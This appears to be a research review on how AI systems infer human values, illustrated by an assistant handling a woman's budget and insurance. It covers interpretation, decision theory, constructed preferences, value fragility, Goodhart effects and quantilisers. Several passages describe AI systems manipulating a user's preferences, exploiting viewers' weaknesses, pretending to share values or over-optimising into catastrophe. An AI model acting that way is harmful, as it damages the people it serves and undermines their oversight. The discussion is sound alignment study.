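Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that even a perfectly clear principle can leave open what it requires in a particular case. He draws on *hermeneutics*, the study of interpretation. A reader of a general rule has to decide which facts of the case matter, how broadly to take the rule, and how much weight to give it against other rules. Adding rules does not remove this step, because the reader has to interpret those too.

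Developers often train a model by showing raters two possible replies and asking which is better. Razeghi reports that Buyl and colleagues sorted such comparisons into three groups. In *consensus* cases, the relevant principles all favour the same reply. In *conflict* cases, at least two principles disagree, and in *indifference* cases, none decides between the replies. Conflict and indifference made up a large part of the data. Raters sometimes disagreed even when the principles did not.

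Maya's request could easily bring two principles into conflict. One reply cancels her gym membership at once, which "be helpful" might favour, and another asks her first, which "respect the user's choices" favours. If raters choose action in most cases like this, the model learns to put helpfulness first, although no written principle gave it priority. Someone who later inspects the training data will see only which reply the raters chose, not how they weighed the two principles or whether they thought about them at all.

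Another problem is that, as Razeghi points out, tests often ask a model to judge fixed replies written by other people or systems, while users see replies the model writes itself. In a test, an assistant might correctly prefer "ask Maya about her insurance" to "cancel Maya's insurance". But when it writes its own reply, it might move her to the cheaper policy that makes her pay the first $9,000 of any treatment, an option the test didn't include.

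Razeghi bounds how misleading such a test can be, using the *total variation distance* between the test replies and the model's own. This is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any set of replies. If we score each reply as a failure or a success, the two failure rates cannot differ by more than this distance. With a distance of 0.12, a test that finds failures in 1% of replies is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%. The bound does not define what counts as a failure, which is still a matter of interpretation.

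Razeghi does not conclude that developers should abandon principles. Judges also have discretion, and people accept this partly because judges have to give reasons that others can review. He wants developers to keep similar records of which principle prevailed and why, and to let a model reconsider its interpretation as a conversation goes on. Such records would make bad judgements easier to find, though people would still need a standard for calling them bad.

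### Does a smaller target limit the damage?

All three versions of the fifth view run into the original difficulty. To learn Maya's present subgoals, the assistant has to decide whether the takeaway dinners are something she wants or something she is failing to avoid. To follow her instruction, it has to work out what she meant by "spending". A good assistant protects its client and respects her decisions, but these standards conflict if she tells it to cancel her insurance. An assistant that always did exactly what she meant would need to learn everything she cares about, which is ambitious value learning.

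Supporters can accept this and still defend the smaller target, because it reduces the harm a wrong interpretation can do. The assistant learns nothing new about Maya when its actions are limited, but the limits can make the largest possible regret much smaller, and with it Armstrong and Mindermann's worst-case bound. If the assistant can only cancel the streaming services and the gym overnight, a mistake will probably mean a dull evening for her and a few minutes on her phone.

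Whoever sets this limit has to know which steps are small and easy to undo. If Maya's gym has let her keep a $60 rate that it no longer offers, cancelling would be harder to undo than it looks. Still, judging that health insurance matters more than a gym membership is easier than writing down a whole utility function. The limit also keeps Maya's savings small, since the two cancellations would save only $100 of the $3,300 she spends each month. To save more, she has to make some decisions herself.

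The reply also relies on Maya's ability to object, which depends on what the assistant tells her. Suppose its morning list includes "Switch to a cheaper health insurer, saving $210 a month", and Maya approves it without learning about the $9,000. The assistant has followed her instruction and checked with her, but she has not really agreed to the risk. A standard that requires advisers to disclose large risks would help. The assistant would still have to judge which risks Maya would consider large, and it could not list every clause of the policy without losing her attention.

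This protection weakens as the job grows. "Increase our sales in Europe" is also an instruction, but carrying it out can affect thousands of people who never see the plan, and many of the steps are harder to undo than a cancelled subscription. The machine could check every step with its principal, but that would leave them with much of the work they wanted to delegate. Checking only the important steps would first require knowing what is important to them.

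## Whether there is a settled fact about what a person wants

There are two reasons an assistant might fail to find out whether Maya wants her insurance. She may have a definite preference that her emails and bank statements don't show, or she may have no definite preference, in which case even a perfect record of her life and brain would leave the question open. Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 doesn't settle which is true, because behaviour would fit every reward function whether or not one of them was really hers.

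The five views require different things to be true. The first requires the most, because a simple, sensible account of Maya can contain her values only if she already has definite ones. The standard assistance game, part of the fourth view, also requires definite values, since it assumes she knows the reward parameter θ from the start. The second view requires less. Armstrong expects people to construct a utility function, so he needs only real partial preferences and enough agreement on how to combine them.

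The third view doesn't need a settled fact about what Maya wants today, but it does need different ways of reflecting to lead her to roughly the same conclusions. The fifth view needs the least to be settled, because she can have a definite wish to spend less even if her attitude to debt is indefinite.

### Solving for Karl

In the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, we know every physical fact about an ordinary man called Karl, including his body, surroundings, history and what he would do in other circumstances, but nothing about what he thinks or what his words mean. The task, which philosophers call *radical interpretation*, is to work out what he believes and wants.

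Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describes two principles Lewis used to work out what a person, Karl, believes and desires. Under *Rationalisation*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, we should look for beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Under *Charity*, Karl should believe roughly what we would believe if we had his evidence, and his basic values should be roughly like ours. If several interpretations tie for best, Lewis held that it is indeterminate which is true, so some questions about Karl can have no answer.

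Charity is necessary because Rationalisation excludes so few interpretations. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives an example with three possibilities that Karl could never tell apart by acting or observing. One interpretation gives them probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them probabilities of 30%, 30% and 0%, and values of 7, 7 and 5. The probability-weighted average value is 7 in both cases, so Karl would behave identically under either interpretation, whatever he learned. Schwarz (2012), in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, uses the same method to construct a person who is certain that all unobserved emeralds are blue and who acts exactly like the rest of us.

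### What choices seem to reveal

Frank Ramsey (1931) and Leonard Savage (1954) proved results that seem to contradict this. A *representation theorem* of their kind starts with a person's preferences. If these obey certain axioms, exactly one set of probabilities and one set of values explains them all as maximising expected value. (The units and zero point of the values remain free.)

The method relies on bets. Suppose Maya can choose between getting $100 if her brother finds a job this year and getting $100 if her landlord raises the rent, and she picks the first. The prize is the same, so she must think her brother finding a job is more likely. With enough bets like this, we could work out her probabilities and then use them to measure her values. If she is indifferent between keeping her gym membership and a fifty-fifty chance of a holiday or nothing, the gym is worth half as much to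 her as the holiday.

This assumes that $100 is worth the same to her in either case. But if her brother had a job, she could stop supporting him and would need the money less. Savage avoids the difficulty by defining outcomes separately from the states of the world in which they occur. Schwarz thinks the conflict with Lewis comes mainly from this way of dividing up acts and outcomes, which he calls unrealistic.

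Elliott accepts the theorems but denies that they let us infer desires from choices. The theorems start from a complete ranking of options, but a choice shows only which option the person ranks first. To find the rest of the ranking, we would have to ask what the person would choose if the options they rank highest were unavailable.

In Elliott's example, Karl is cycling when he meets another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on and let the other cyclist go round him than stop. To confirm this second preference, we take away his ability to change lanes. If he doesn't know this, he will still try to change lanes. If he does know, he may suspect that the other cyclist is stuck too, and stop. We would then record the opposite of his actual preference, because our test changed what he believed about the other cyclist.

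An assistant could make the same mistake. If it told Maya that only two insurers would cover her, she might wonder what was wrong with her medical record and choose the more expensive one. Lewis asked instead what Karl would do if he had different evidence. Elliott argues that this does not give a full ranking either, since what people see and hear rarely amounts to learning that exactly two options remain.

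### A trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that every existing representation theorem fails the interpreter in at least one of three ways.

**Underdetermination.** Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes fairly mild demands on people's preferences, so we can infer only the product of probability and value from them. Suppose Maya is thinking about three things that could happen to her brother this year. The table shows two readings of her preferences.

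| What happens to her brother | Her probability, reading A | Value to her, reading A | Her probability, reading B | Value to her, reading B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He finds a job | 20% | 20 | 40% | 15 |
| Nothing changes | 30% | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| He loses his flat | 50% | −8 | 30% | −20 |

The products are 4, 0 and −4 under reading A, and 6, 0 and −6 under reading B, so they differ only in scale. Every piece of news therefore ranks the same under both readings, including partial news such as "he won't lose his flat". But under A she expects the worst and could live with it, while under B she is hopeful and would be devastated if it happened.

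The difference matters to an assistant that knows more than Maya does. Suppose it knows it can either raise her chance of a job by ten percentage points or cut her chance of losing the flat by ten points, with the probability of "nothing changes" adjusting to compensate. Under A, help with the job is worth 2 and help with the flat 0.8. Under B, the figures are 1.5 and 2. To improve on Maya's choices, the assistant has to combine her values with its own better estimates, which requires separating her values from her beliefs, and it can't do that from her preferences alone.

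**Inapplicability.** Savage gets a unique answer by requiring much more of the person, who must have preferences about acts that bring about the same consequence whatever happens. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that one such act would have to produce the same result if a meteorite killed everyone as if humanity survived for another 200,000 years. Later work reduced the number of such acts the theorem needs to two, but even two are too many for a theory of what it takes to have desires at all, because Maya has desires and has never considered such an act.

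Other theorists add further facts about the person. James Joyce adds a basic fact about which of two things she believes more strongly. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as whether she would rather learn "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" or "if it's beef, there will be beer". Either addition gives a unique answer, but an interpreter with only physical facts cannot reach that answer. For example, we cannot offer her a choice between the two conditionals as we could between chicken with wine and beef with beer.

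Maya's assistant is better off than this interpreter because it can ask her what she thinks is likely. It then has to assume that she answers sincerely and knows what she believes, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what the person believes and wants. They deny only that it can be deduced from the physical facts and existing decision theory. They concede that they have not ruled out every possible theory, though they think it foolhardy to hope for a better one.

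### The best defence of Lewis

Elliott replies that Lewis never needed the theorems. In Lewis's mature theory, a state is a desire because of the role that states of its kind typically play in people, including what causes them and what they lead people to do. We ordinarily take people to be only roughly rational, so Karl does not have to satisfy Savage's axioms. We also don't have to know his experiences or options before working out his beliefs, because we solve for all of them together, as with simultaneous equations.

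Where several interpretations fit equally well, Lewis relied on what he called principles of humanity, which favour desires we can make sense of. His example of a desire that fails this test is a basic craving for a saucer of mud. These principles would also exclude the reading on which Maya hates everything she does.

This theory draws on other people's behaviour as well as the person's own. Lewis wrote that Karl might desire fame even if nothing he did suggested it, because he is in a state that makes other people pursue fame. Maya might likewise dread hospital bills without ever acting on that fear. Theorem 1 does not rule out learning this, because it covers only inferences from her own policy.

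Lewis said very little about what the principles of humanity are, which weakens the defence. Someone has to judge which desires make sense, and two accounts of Maya's skipped check-ups both make sense. Lewis could accept this, because he thought that ordinary psychology settles little about rare and unusual cases, and that someone like a compulsive thief may have truly confused desires. If the theory left much more open than that, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. On his view, then, there is a settled fact about whether Maya wants a home, but perhaps none about how she would weigh her brother's comfort against a large medical debt she has never faced.

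### Preferences made on the spot

Psychologists have found indefinite answers in much more ordinary cases. In the anchoring experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, even though the digits carried no information about the goods. If Maya would pay $10 for a bottle after writing down a low number and $20 after a high one, it is hard to see why either should count as her real price.

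She could still have a definite preference between two bottles. An anchor could raise or lower all her prices without changing their order. The experiment is good evidence that people don't have an exact dollar value for everything, but it doesn't show that they have no preferences until someone asks.

Preference reversals affect the order of a person's preferences as well. In the classic case, studied by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Suppose Maya values a 90% chance of $10 at $9 and a 10% chance of $90 at $12, but would choose the first. A trader could sell her the second bet for $12, swap it for the first, and buy that back for $9. She would have agreed to every trade and ended up with no bet and $3 less.

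One explanation is that she has a settled preference and one of the two questions distorts it. For instance, being asked for a price may draw her attention to the $90. Another is that she has no settled preference, and each question produces its own answer. The reversal alone can't establish which explanation is right, but it does show that an assistant that learned her values from prices could act differently on her behalf from one that learned them from choices.

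Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review many findings and conclude that asking people what they want partly creates the answer. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. After making a choice, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less.

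Their review also contains evidence that some of what people want is stable. People often keep the same goal while changing how they pursue it, and broad values such as security and benevolence persist over long periods. Choosing changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. The evidence varies in strength. Kanwal and Tran cite a meta-analysis for the *sunk-cost effect*, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it. They rely on classic experiments and survey research for the claim that questions create preferences.

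Political opinions can change just as much. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Stuart Armstrong reports a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. Among respondents who were first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 73% agreed. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the order of the questions would have changed the answers of at least 37% of people.

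Armstrong concludes that most of these people had no "true" view on the matter, only a mild attachment to press freedom and another to their country. The order of the questions determined which one came to mind first. A less sceptical explanation is that someone who has just demanded access for American journalists may notice that fairness requires the same for the other side, and fairness may be what they cared about all along. In that case they had a settled value, which only the second order brought out. The survey is also compatible with many people having firm views, since up to 63 people in 100 could have given the same answer in either order.

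### When the machine changes the answer

Armstrong argues that if Maya's values depend on small chance events, a powerful machine can manipulate them by arranging those events. But if we ignore everything that depends on chance, he argues, too little remains to tell the machine what to do.

Suppose the assistant scores two plans for the year out of 10. The first plan, which scores 6, is to find savings that leave her life much as it is. The second is to send her articles about the joys of frugality until she stops wanting to eat at restaurants, and then cut that spending. The second plan scores 2 by her present values but 9 by the values she would have in December. An assistant that aims to satisfy her December values will therefore choose the second plan.

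Judging everything by her present values would prevent this, but it would also rule out good changes. A cooking class might score 2 by her present tastes and 9 by the tastes she would acquire. These scores are the same as for the articles, so no rule based only on scores can distinguish a class she signed up for from a campaign she didn't know about. The assistant has to consider how the change comes about.

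Kanwal and Tran therefore argue that designers should ensure that a person's preferences develop in ways that are coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. In their model, a machine's actions affect both the world and the person's preferences. They think this influence is unavoidable. Even the order of the assistant's morning list could affect what Maya cancels. They also note that schools and public health campaigns shape people's desires on purpose, often for good reasons.

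It is hard to say which influences are acceptable. The last of their conditions brings back the problem that people may approve of whatever process shaped them. Armstrong thinks, as in his research agenda, that value judgements are unavoidable. His example is whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values. He answers by asking "do you want it to?" and adds that people will probably decide this while sober.

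A commenter under his post suggested that the world should move, at each moment, towards what the people alive then value. This would let values change freely, but it would give no protection against a machine changing those values.

### What would settle the question

Nobody can settle this question for all of Maya's values at once, but the assistant can test one value at a time. It could ask about her insurance in several ways, varying the order of the questions, their wording and the time of day, then show her any inconsistencies and let her think. If her answers converge regardless of how the questions were first asked, she probably had a stable preference that the early questions obscured. If her answers still vary even though she knows all the relevant facts, that is evidence that she had no definite preference.

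The test is flawed because repeated questions could create the preference they seem to uncover. Maya cannot forget the first conversation and start again, so the assistant would have to compare her with similar people who heard the questions in a different order. No experiment could settle the remaining philosophical dispute. If two interpretations fit everything about her equally well, Lewis would say the truth is indeterminate between them, while Hattiangadi and Stefánsson would say one could still be correct.

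If Maya has a hidden preference, the assistant should keep looking for it, and meanwhile it can give each possibility a probability, as it did when it put a 75% chance on her being indifferent to insurance. If she has no settled preference, that 75% isn't the probability of anything, and more questions may only push her towards an answer.

The assistant can still help Maya a good deal. Suppose her answers, depending on how it asks, range between those she reached after the two courses of advice, so her insurance is worth between $3,600 and $9,000 a year to her. The policy costs $5,400, so the assistant cannot say whether she should keep it. But if the assistant found the same cover for $3,000, buying that would be better at every value in the range than keeping her current policy or going uninsured. It could recommend the switch without knowing exactly how much she fears debt.

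If no such policy exists, the assistant should leave the insurance in place, tell Maya that her answers conflict, and show her the figures in more than one form. She would then have to make up her mind, and the assistant should treat her decision as settling the matter for now, even if there was no right answer beforehand.

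## How much harm a nearly right reading can do

Suppose the assistant thinks Maya's $60-a-month gym membership is worth $50 a month to her, when it is worth $70. It cancels the membership, and she is $10 a month worse off. If every nearly right reading did so little harm, the ambiguity in her behaviour would matter much less, because the assistant could rule out the absurd readings and act on any sensible one. But if a small mistake about her values can ruin the outcome, ruling out the absurd readings does not make it safe to act. We can't learn which is true from Armstrong and Mindermann's worst-case bound on regret, because it isn't limited to readings close to her actual values.

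### A reading that leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine whose goal covers only some of the things a person cares about. In its model, the world has several attributes, and the person's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The machine keeps improving the world according to a goal that leaves out at least one attribute.

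Suppose Maya has ten units of money to divide between savings (a) and protection against illness and debt (b). Her utility is ln a + ln b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The machine's reading of her utility includes only savings.

| Savings | Protection | Maya's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

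If Maya starts with too little saved, at (2, 8), the machine helps her at first. It then goes past the best point, though at (6, 4) the loss is so small that she might not notice it. As protection approaches zero, her utility falls without limit while the machine's own measure keeps rising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a model of a website that recommends content. The designer cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the goal included, optimising it eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

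Their main theorem gives conditions under which this always happens. For any level of utility, however low, the machine eventually pushes the person down to it if:

1. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is *compact*. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

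The first condition holds, for example, if each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before and two technical requirements are met. (The theorem assumes a utility function defined at every real number. The logarithm is undefined at zero, so Maya's case illustrates the theorem but isn't strictly an instance of it.) The second condition is easier to break. If the law guaranteed Maya at least 2 units of protection, the machine would have to stop at (8, 2), where her utility is 2.77. That is 0.45 less than the best division would give her, a real loss but not a disaster.

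### Errors that a strong search will find

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection by Neth, who thinks this model covers too few kinds of mistake. A machine's goal could depend on everything a person cares about and still be simpler than the person's values.

Cross and colleagues study machines whose values agree with people's in all but a small fraction of situations. In their railway example, a machine controls two switches, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. A machine could agree with people about the first three settings, or 75% of them, but value the crash at 1. It would then cause the crash, because it values that setting most.

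There is a proof that if people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong state can let through a machine that ranks the worst state highest. With 20 on-off switches there are 1,048,576 possible states, so to rule out such a machine, the test would have to reject an error rate of about one in a million, which is a single wrong state.

The theorem shows that such a machine is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. Under a strong search, though, even a small share of errors can determine the outcome. Suppose the machine is wrong about a random 1% of the million settings and gives each of those a random value between 0 and 1. About 1,000 of them will then look better than anything people value. The machine will choose one of these, which is in effect a random setting, even though it was right about 99% of the settings.

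A random state of the whole world would be much worse than a random setting of some switches. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable machine with almost any fixed goal about outcomes causes a catastrophe. The danger comes from the machine's competence, which the paper illustrates by comparing two robots. One takes its actions from an untrained network, so it falls over and lies there. The other is superintelligent and tries to produce whatever camera images an untrained network happens to score highly, which could mean rearranging the world into something unrecognisable.

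Marklund and colleagues argue that specifying a safe goal of this kind would take an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. Their result applies to goals that stay fixed. They acknowledge that most known cases of machines exploiting a badly specified goal were benign and that designers could usually correct the goal.

Confusing a means with an end is another small mistake that can have a large effect. Suppose a holiday is worth 100 to Maya and takes 50 weeks to save for, so it brings her an average of 2 a week. Having the money is worth nothing to her in itself. If the machine assigns a value of 5 a week to having it, a twentieth of the value of the holiday, it will keep the money and never book the holiday. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simple environment in which the agent faces another long wait each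 time it reaches the goal.

### A slightly wrong model of the person

The assistant may also misjudge Maya's values because it has a slightly wrong idea of how she turns them into actions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved two contrasting results about how much such errors matter.

The pessimistic result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake. For any model and any record of actions, we can describe a person who differs from the model as little as we like in every situation, but whose values the learner gets badly wrong, with a squared error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the record, which are a tiny part of what the person might do but all that the learner sees.

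Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. If people's choices satisfy a condition called *strong log-concavity*, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model. Roughly, this means that if increasing some value makes an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues admit that some simple navigation problems violate the condition.

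Hong and colleagues' experiments support the optimistic result. They simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the model came closer to how they really played, the inferred reward steadily improved. But the learner only had to infer one number, such as the position of the landing pad, and they assumed that a single reward fitted the data best.

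Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, drop that assumption and reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They also measure error differently, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every policy in opposite order. Their measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that even the smallest error in the assumed discount factor, or about how the world works, can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they call very large. A wrong value of β does no harm by this measure, provided a single β governs all the person's choices.

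A tiny error in the discount factor can do a lot of damage. Suppose Maya is neutral about commuting and her discount factor is 0.89, but the assistant assumes 0.9. It then can't distinguish her from someone who gains 9,000 from each trip to the office and loses 10,000 on each trip home, because 9,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = 0. If it settles on that description and later learns her real discount factor, it will value a round trip at 9,000 − 0.89 × 10,000 = 100. It might then send her back and forth to the office and neglect everything else.

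The assistant could avoid this by ruling out such enormous, cancelling rewards. Skalse and Abate think such restrictions might remove some of their negative results, as long as they don't also exclude the person's true values. A learner can therefore tolerate small errors in its model of Maya if it assumes a lot about her, but not if it considers every reward function.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further off. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the larger one.

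*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still working out how to get what they want. If we know only that their average regret shrinks towards zero, we can learn which action they prefer in each state, but nothing general about how they value the alternatives. Stronger assumptions limit the error in the inferred reward, but the limit is looser for states the person rarely visits, so rare events such as a hospital stay remain hard to learn about.

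In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) argue that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values. They add that a machine may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it without restrictions.

In one simulation, a system recommended one video a day and earned a reward when the user watched to the end. When the system knew both what users liked and which tricks worked on them, such as cliffhangers, users finished 77% of the videos but were about 2.4 points per video worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would like best got only 46% of users to finish, but left them about 3 points better off. A system that started out knowing only users' preferences did less harm at first, then more as it learned which tricks worked.

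All the harmful systems had the goal of getting people to finish videos, which was the wrong goal from the start. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a machine with the wrong goal does more harm when it understands people's weaknesses, but it doesn't test a machine that acts on a nearly right reading of what people want.

### The case that near misses are cheap

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is "fragile". A machine whose values left out boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this example only shows what happens when a whole component is missing, whereas a machine that learns from a lot of data is more likely to get every component slightly wrong.

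Maya's ten units illustrate the difference. This time the machine includes protection in its reading but gives it too little weight compared with savings.

| Weight on protection | Savings | Protection | Maya's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.00 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| 20% too low | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.21 |
| 90% too low | 9.09 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 99% too low | 9.90 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

A 20% error lowers her utility by almost nothing, and the loss would be equally small if she had 1,000 units to divide. This supports Grace, but a mistake about the *shape* of her values can be worse. Suppose the machine gets protection right but treats every extra unit of savings as worth the same, so it maximises a + ln b. With ten units it chooses (9, 1), and her utility is 2.20, about 1.0 below the best she could have. With 1,000 units it chooses (999, 1), which is about 5.5 below the best. The same mistake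 does more harm when there are more units to divide.

Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but she expects that developers could make such failures rare. She thinks a machine that learned her values as well as these systems learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

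The comparison with an image generator is weaker for a machine that searches for the best possible outcome. The generator produces typical faces, so a rare green one does little harm. If we searched millions of its faces for the one that scored highest on a slightly faulty measure of beauty, we would be much more likely to get a strange one.

Grace also points out that people's values differ without causing disaster, and that one person might reach different values depending on how they reflected. Human values therefore cover a range. If a machine's values fell within it, she argues, we should expect a future no worse than one shaped by some other person's values. She adds that incentives keep most people with bad values from doing much harm, though incentives may work less well on more capable machines. She doesn't know how wide the safe range is, and accepts that the values of a machine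 that only pretended to share ours could fall far outside it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* includes the reply that similar values can lead to very different outcomes under extreme optimisation. Classical utilitarians want to increase happiness and reduce suffering, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Today the two groups often think alike. With unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Our experience of living with people who disagree comes from a world where nobody has had that much power.

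### Correcting the reading along the way

A nearly right reading also does less harm if people can correct it in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a person who gives the machine a new goal at regular intervals, naming the attributes that matter most to her at that point. At (2, 8), an extra unit of savings is worth about four times as much to Maya as an extra unit of protection, so she asks for savings. She tells the machine to stop at (5, 5), where an extra unit of either is worth the same to her.

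Such corrections to the machine's goal provably improve the person's situation if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often she checks, and doesn't interfere with her ability to change its goal. If it might waste resources, the only way to guarantee that she won't end up worse off is to switch it off immediately.

Another remedy is to have the machine leave every omitted attribute as it found it. In Maya's case the machine then couldn't do anything, because each extra unit of savings has to come out of her protection. The two remedies work better together. If at each stage the machine trades only between what she cares about most and least, and leaves everything else alone, it eventually reaches the best possible state. But she has to know how much each thing matters to her, and notice in time when something gets worse, which is easier with groceries than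 with insurance.

### What evidence would decide

The dispute depends partly on how often a machine makes very large errors. Suppose it overrates one plan in 1,000 so badly that the plan looks better than any good one. The best-looking of 100 plans will still be good about 90% of the time, but the best-looking of 10,000 will almost certainly be one that the machine overrated. A machine could therefore do well in every small test and fail once it could search among many more plans.

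Errors have a *heavy tail* if extreme ones, though rare, are much more common than a bell curve would predict. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as the tail of the errors grows heavier compared with that of the true goal, further optimisation becomes useless, then harmful, and in the worst case the expected loss has no limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this work to errors that depend on the goal. They find that this dependence makes no essential difference when both the errors and the goal have light tails, but they construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which optimising too hard does harm.

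Researchers could therefore let a machine optimise for a learned reading more and more strongly, and ask people to judge the results independently. Results that keep improving or level off would support Grace's view, while results that peak and then get worse would support the view that value is fragile. Cross and colleagues cite measurements by Gao and colleagues of how such losses grew in GPT-3 language models. Steady improvement would be reassuring only up to the strongest optimisation tried, and people might not recognise a bad result if its harms appeared years later.

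They could also check what kind of mistakes the machine makes. If it gives Maya's protection slightly too little weight in both ordinary months and emergencies, its error will probably do little harm. If it is accurate about ordinary months but gives protection no weight in emergencies, its error is dangerous, even though its average accuracy may look excellent.

### Choosing from the better ordinary actions

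Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design that limits the damage without settling the dispute. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not that causes a crash. Her alternative, a *quantiliser*, takes the actions that an ordinary trader might choose, ranks them by expected profit, and picks one at random from the best fraction q, rather than looking for the most profitable action.

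If c is any hidden cost that is never negative, then

expected c under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected c under ordinary behaviour.

A quantiliser chooses only from the best fraction q of actions, and makes each of them 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, no expected harm can grow by more than that factor.

Suppose people in Maya's position would normally be equally likely to choose any of 1,000 budgets. One budget drops her insurance and looks best because it saves the most money, but it has a hidden cost of $20,000.

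| How the assistant chooses | Chance of dropping the insurance | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.1% | $20 |
| At random from the best 10% | 1% | $200 |
| At random from the best 1% | 10% | $2,000 |
| The best-looking budget | 100% | $20,000 |

A smaller q gives better results by the machine's own measure but weaker protection. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests choosing q based on how much risk we can accept. The designers don't have to know what the hidden cost is, but they need ordinary behaviour to be reasonably safe. *When to use quantilization* defends a related assumption, that people may forget to warn a machine about some failures but are unlikely to overlook mistakes they often make themselves. This assumption may be less true of Maya's skipped check-ups, which could be a mistake she makes every year.

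The protection also weakens over a sequence of choices. If the assistant picks from the best 10% at each of three steps, it can make a harmful combination up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as usual. Choosing among complete three-step plans would keep the factor at 10, but the designers would need to know which of these plans people ordinarily follow.

A quantiliser will also sometimes choose a good budget over an excellent one, and it will almost never find a plan that nobody would ordinarily think of. That matters little for help with Maya's bills, but it rules out most of what ambitious value learning is for, which is to do better for her than any person could.

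## Whether current language models read intentions well enough

If we asked a current language model whether an assistant should cancel Maya's health insurance overnight to save $450 a month, it would very probably answer that the assistant should check with her first. The device in Yudkowsky's burning building had no such knowledge. Perhaps language models have already learned most of what a machine needs to know about people, just from training on human writing.

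### What a model can tell us about values

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett claims that MIRI's researchers expected *value identification* to be hard, not that they expected machines to misunderstand people. Value identification means producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones accurately enough for a machine to optimise it safely. A machine that understands our values does not necessarily provide such a function, because it could lie about them or keep quiet. But GPT-4 judges outcomes when asked, and Barnett thought its judgements were close to an average person's. He expected that people could soon use a later model as the function by asking it to judge any outcome.

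One of Barnett's examples comes from a 2017 talk by Soares, who described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at such a task, and he thought MIRI's researchers should probably conclude that alignment was easier than they had believed.

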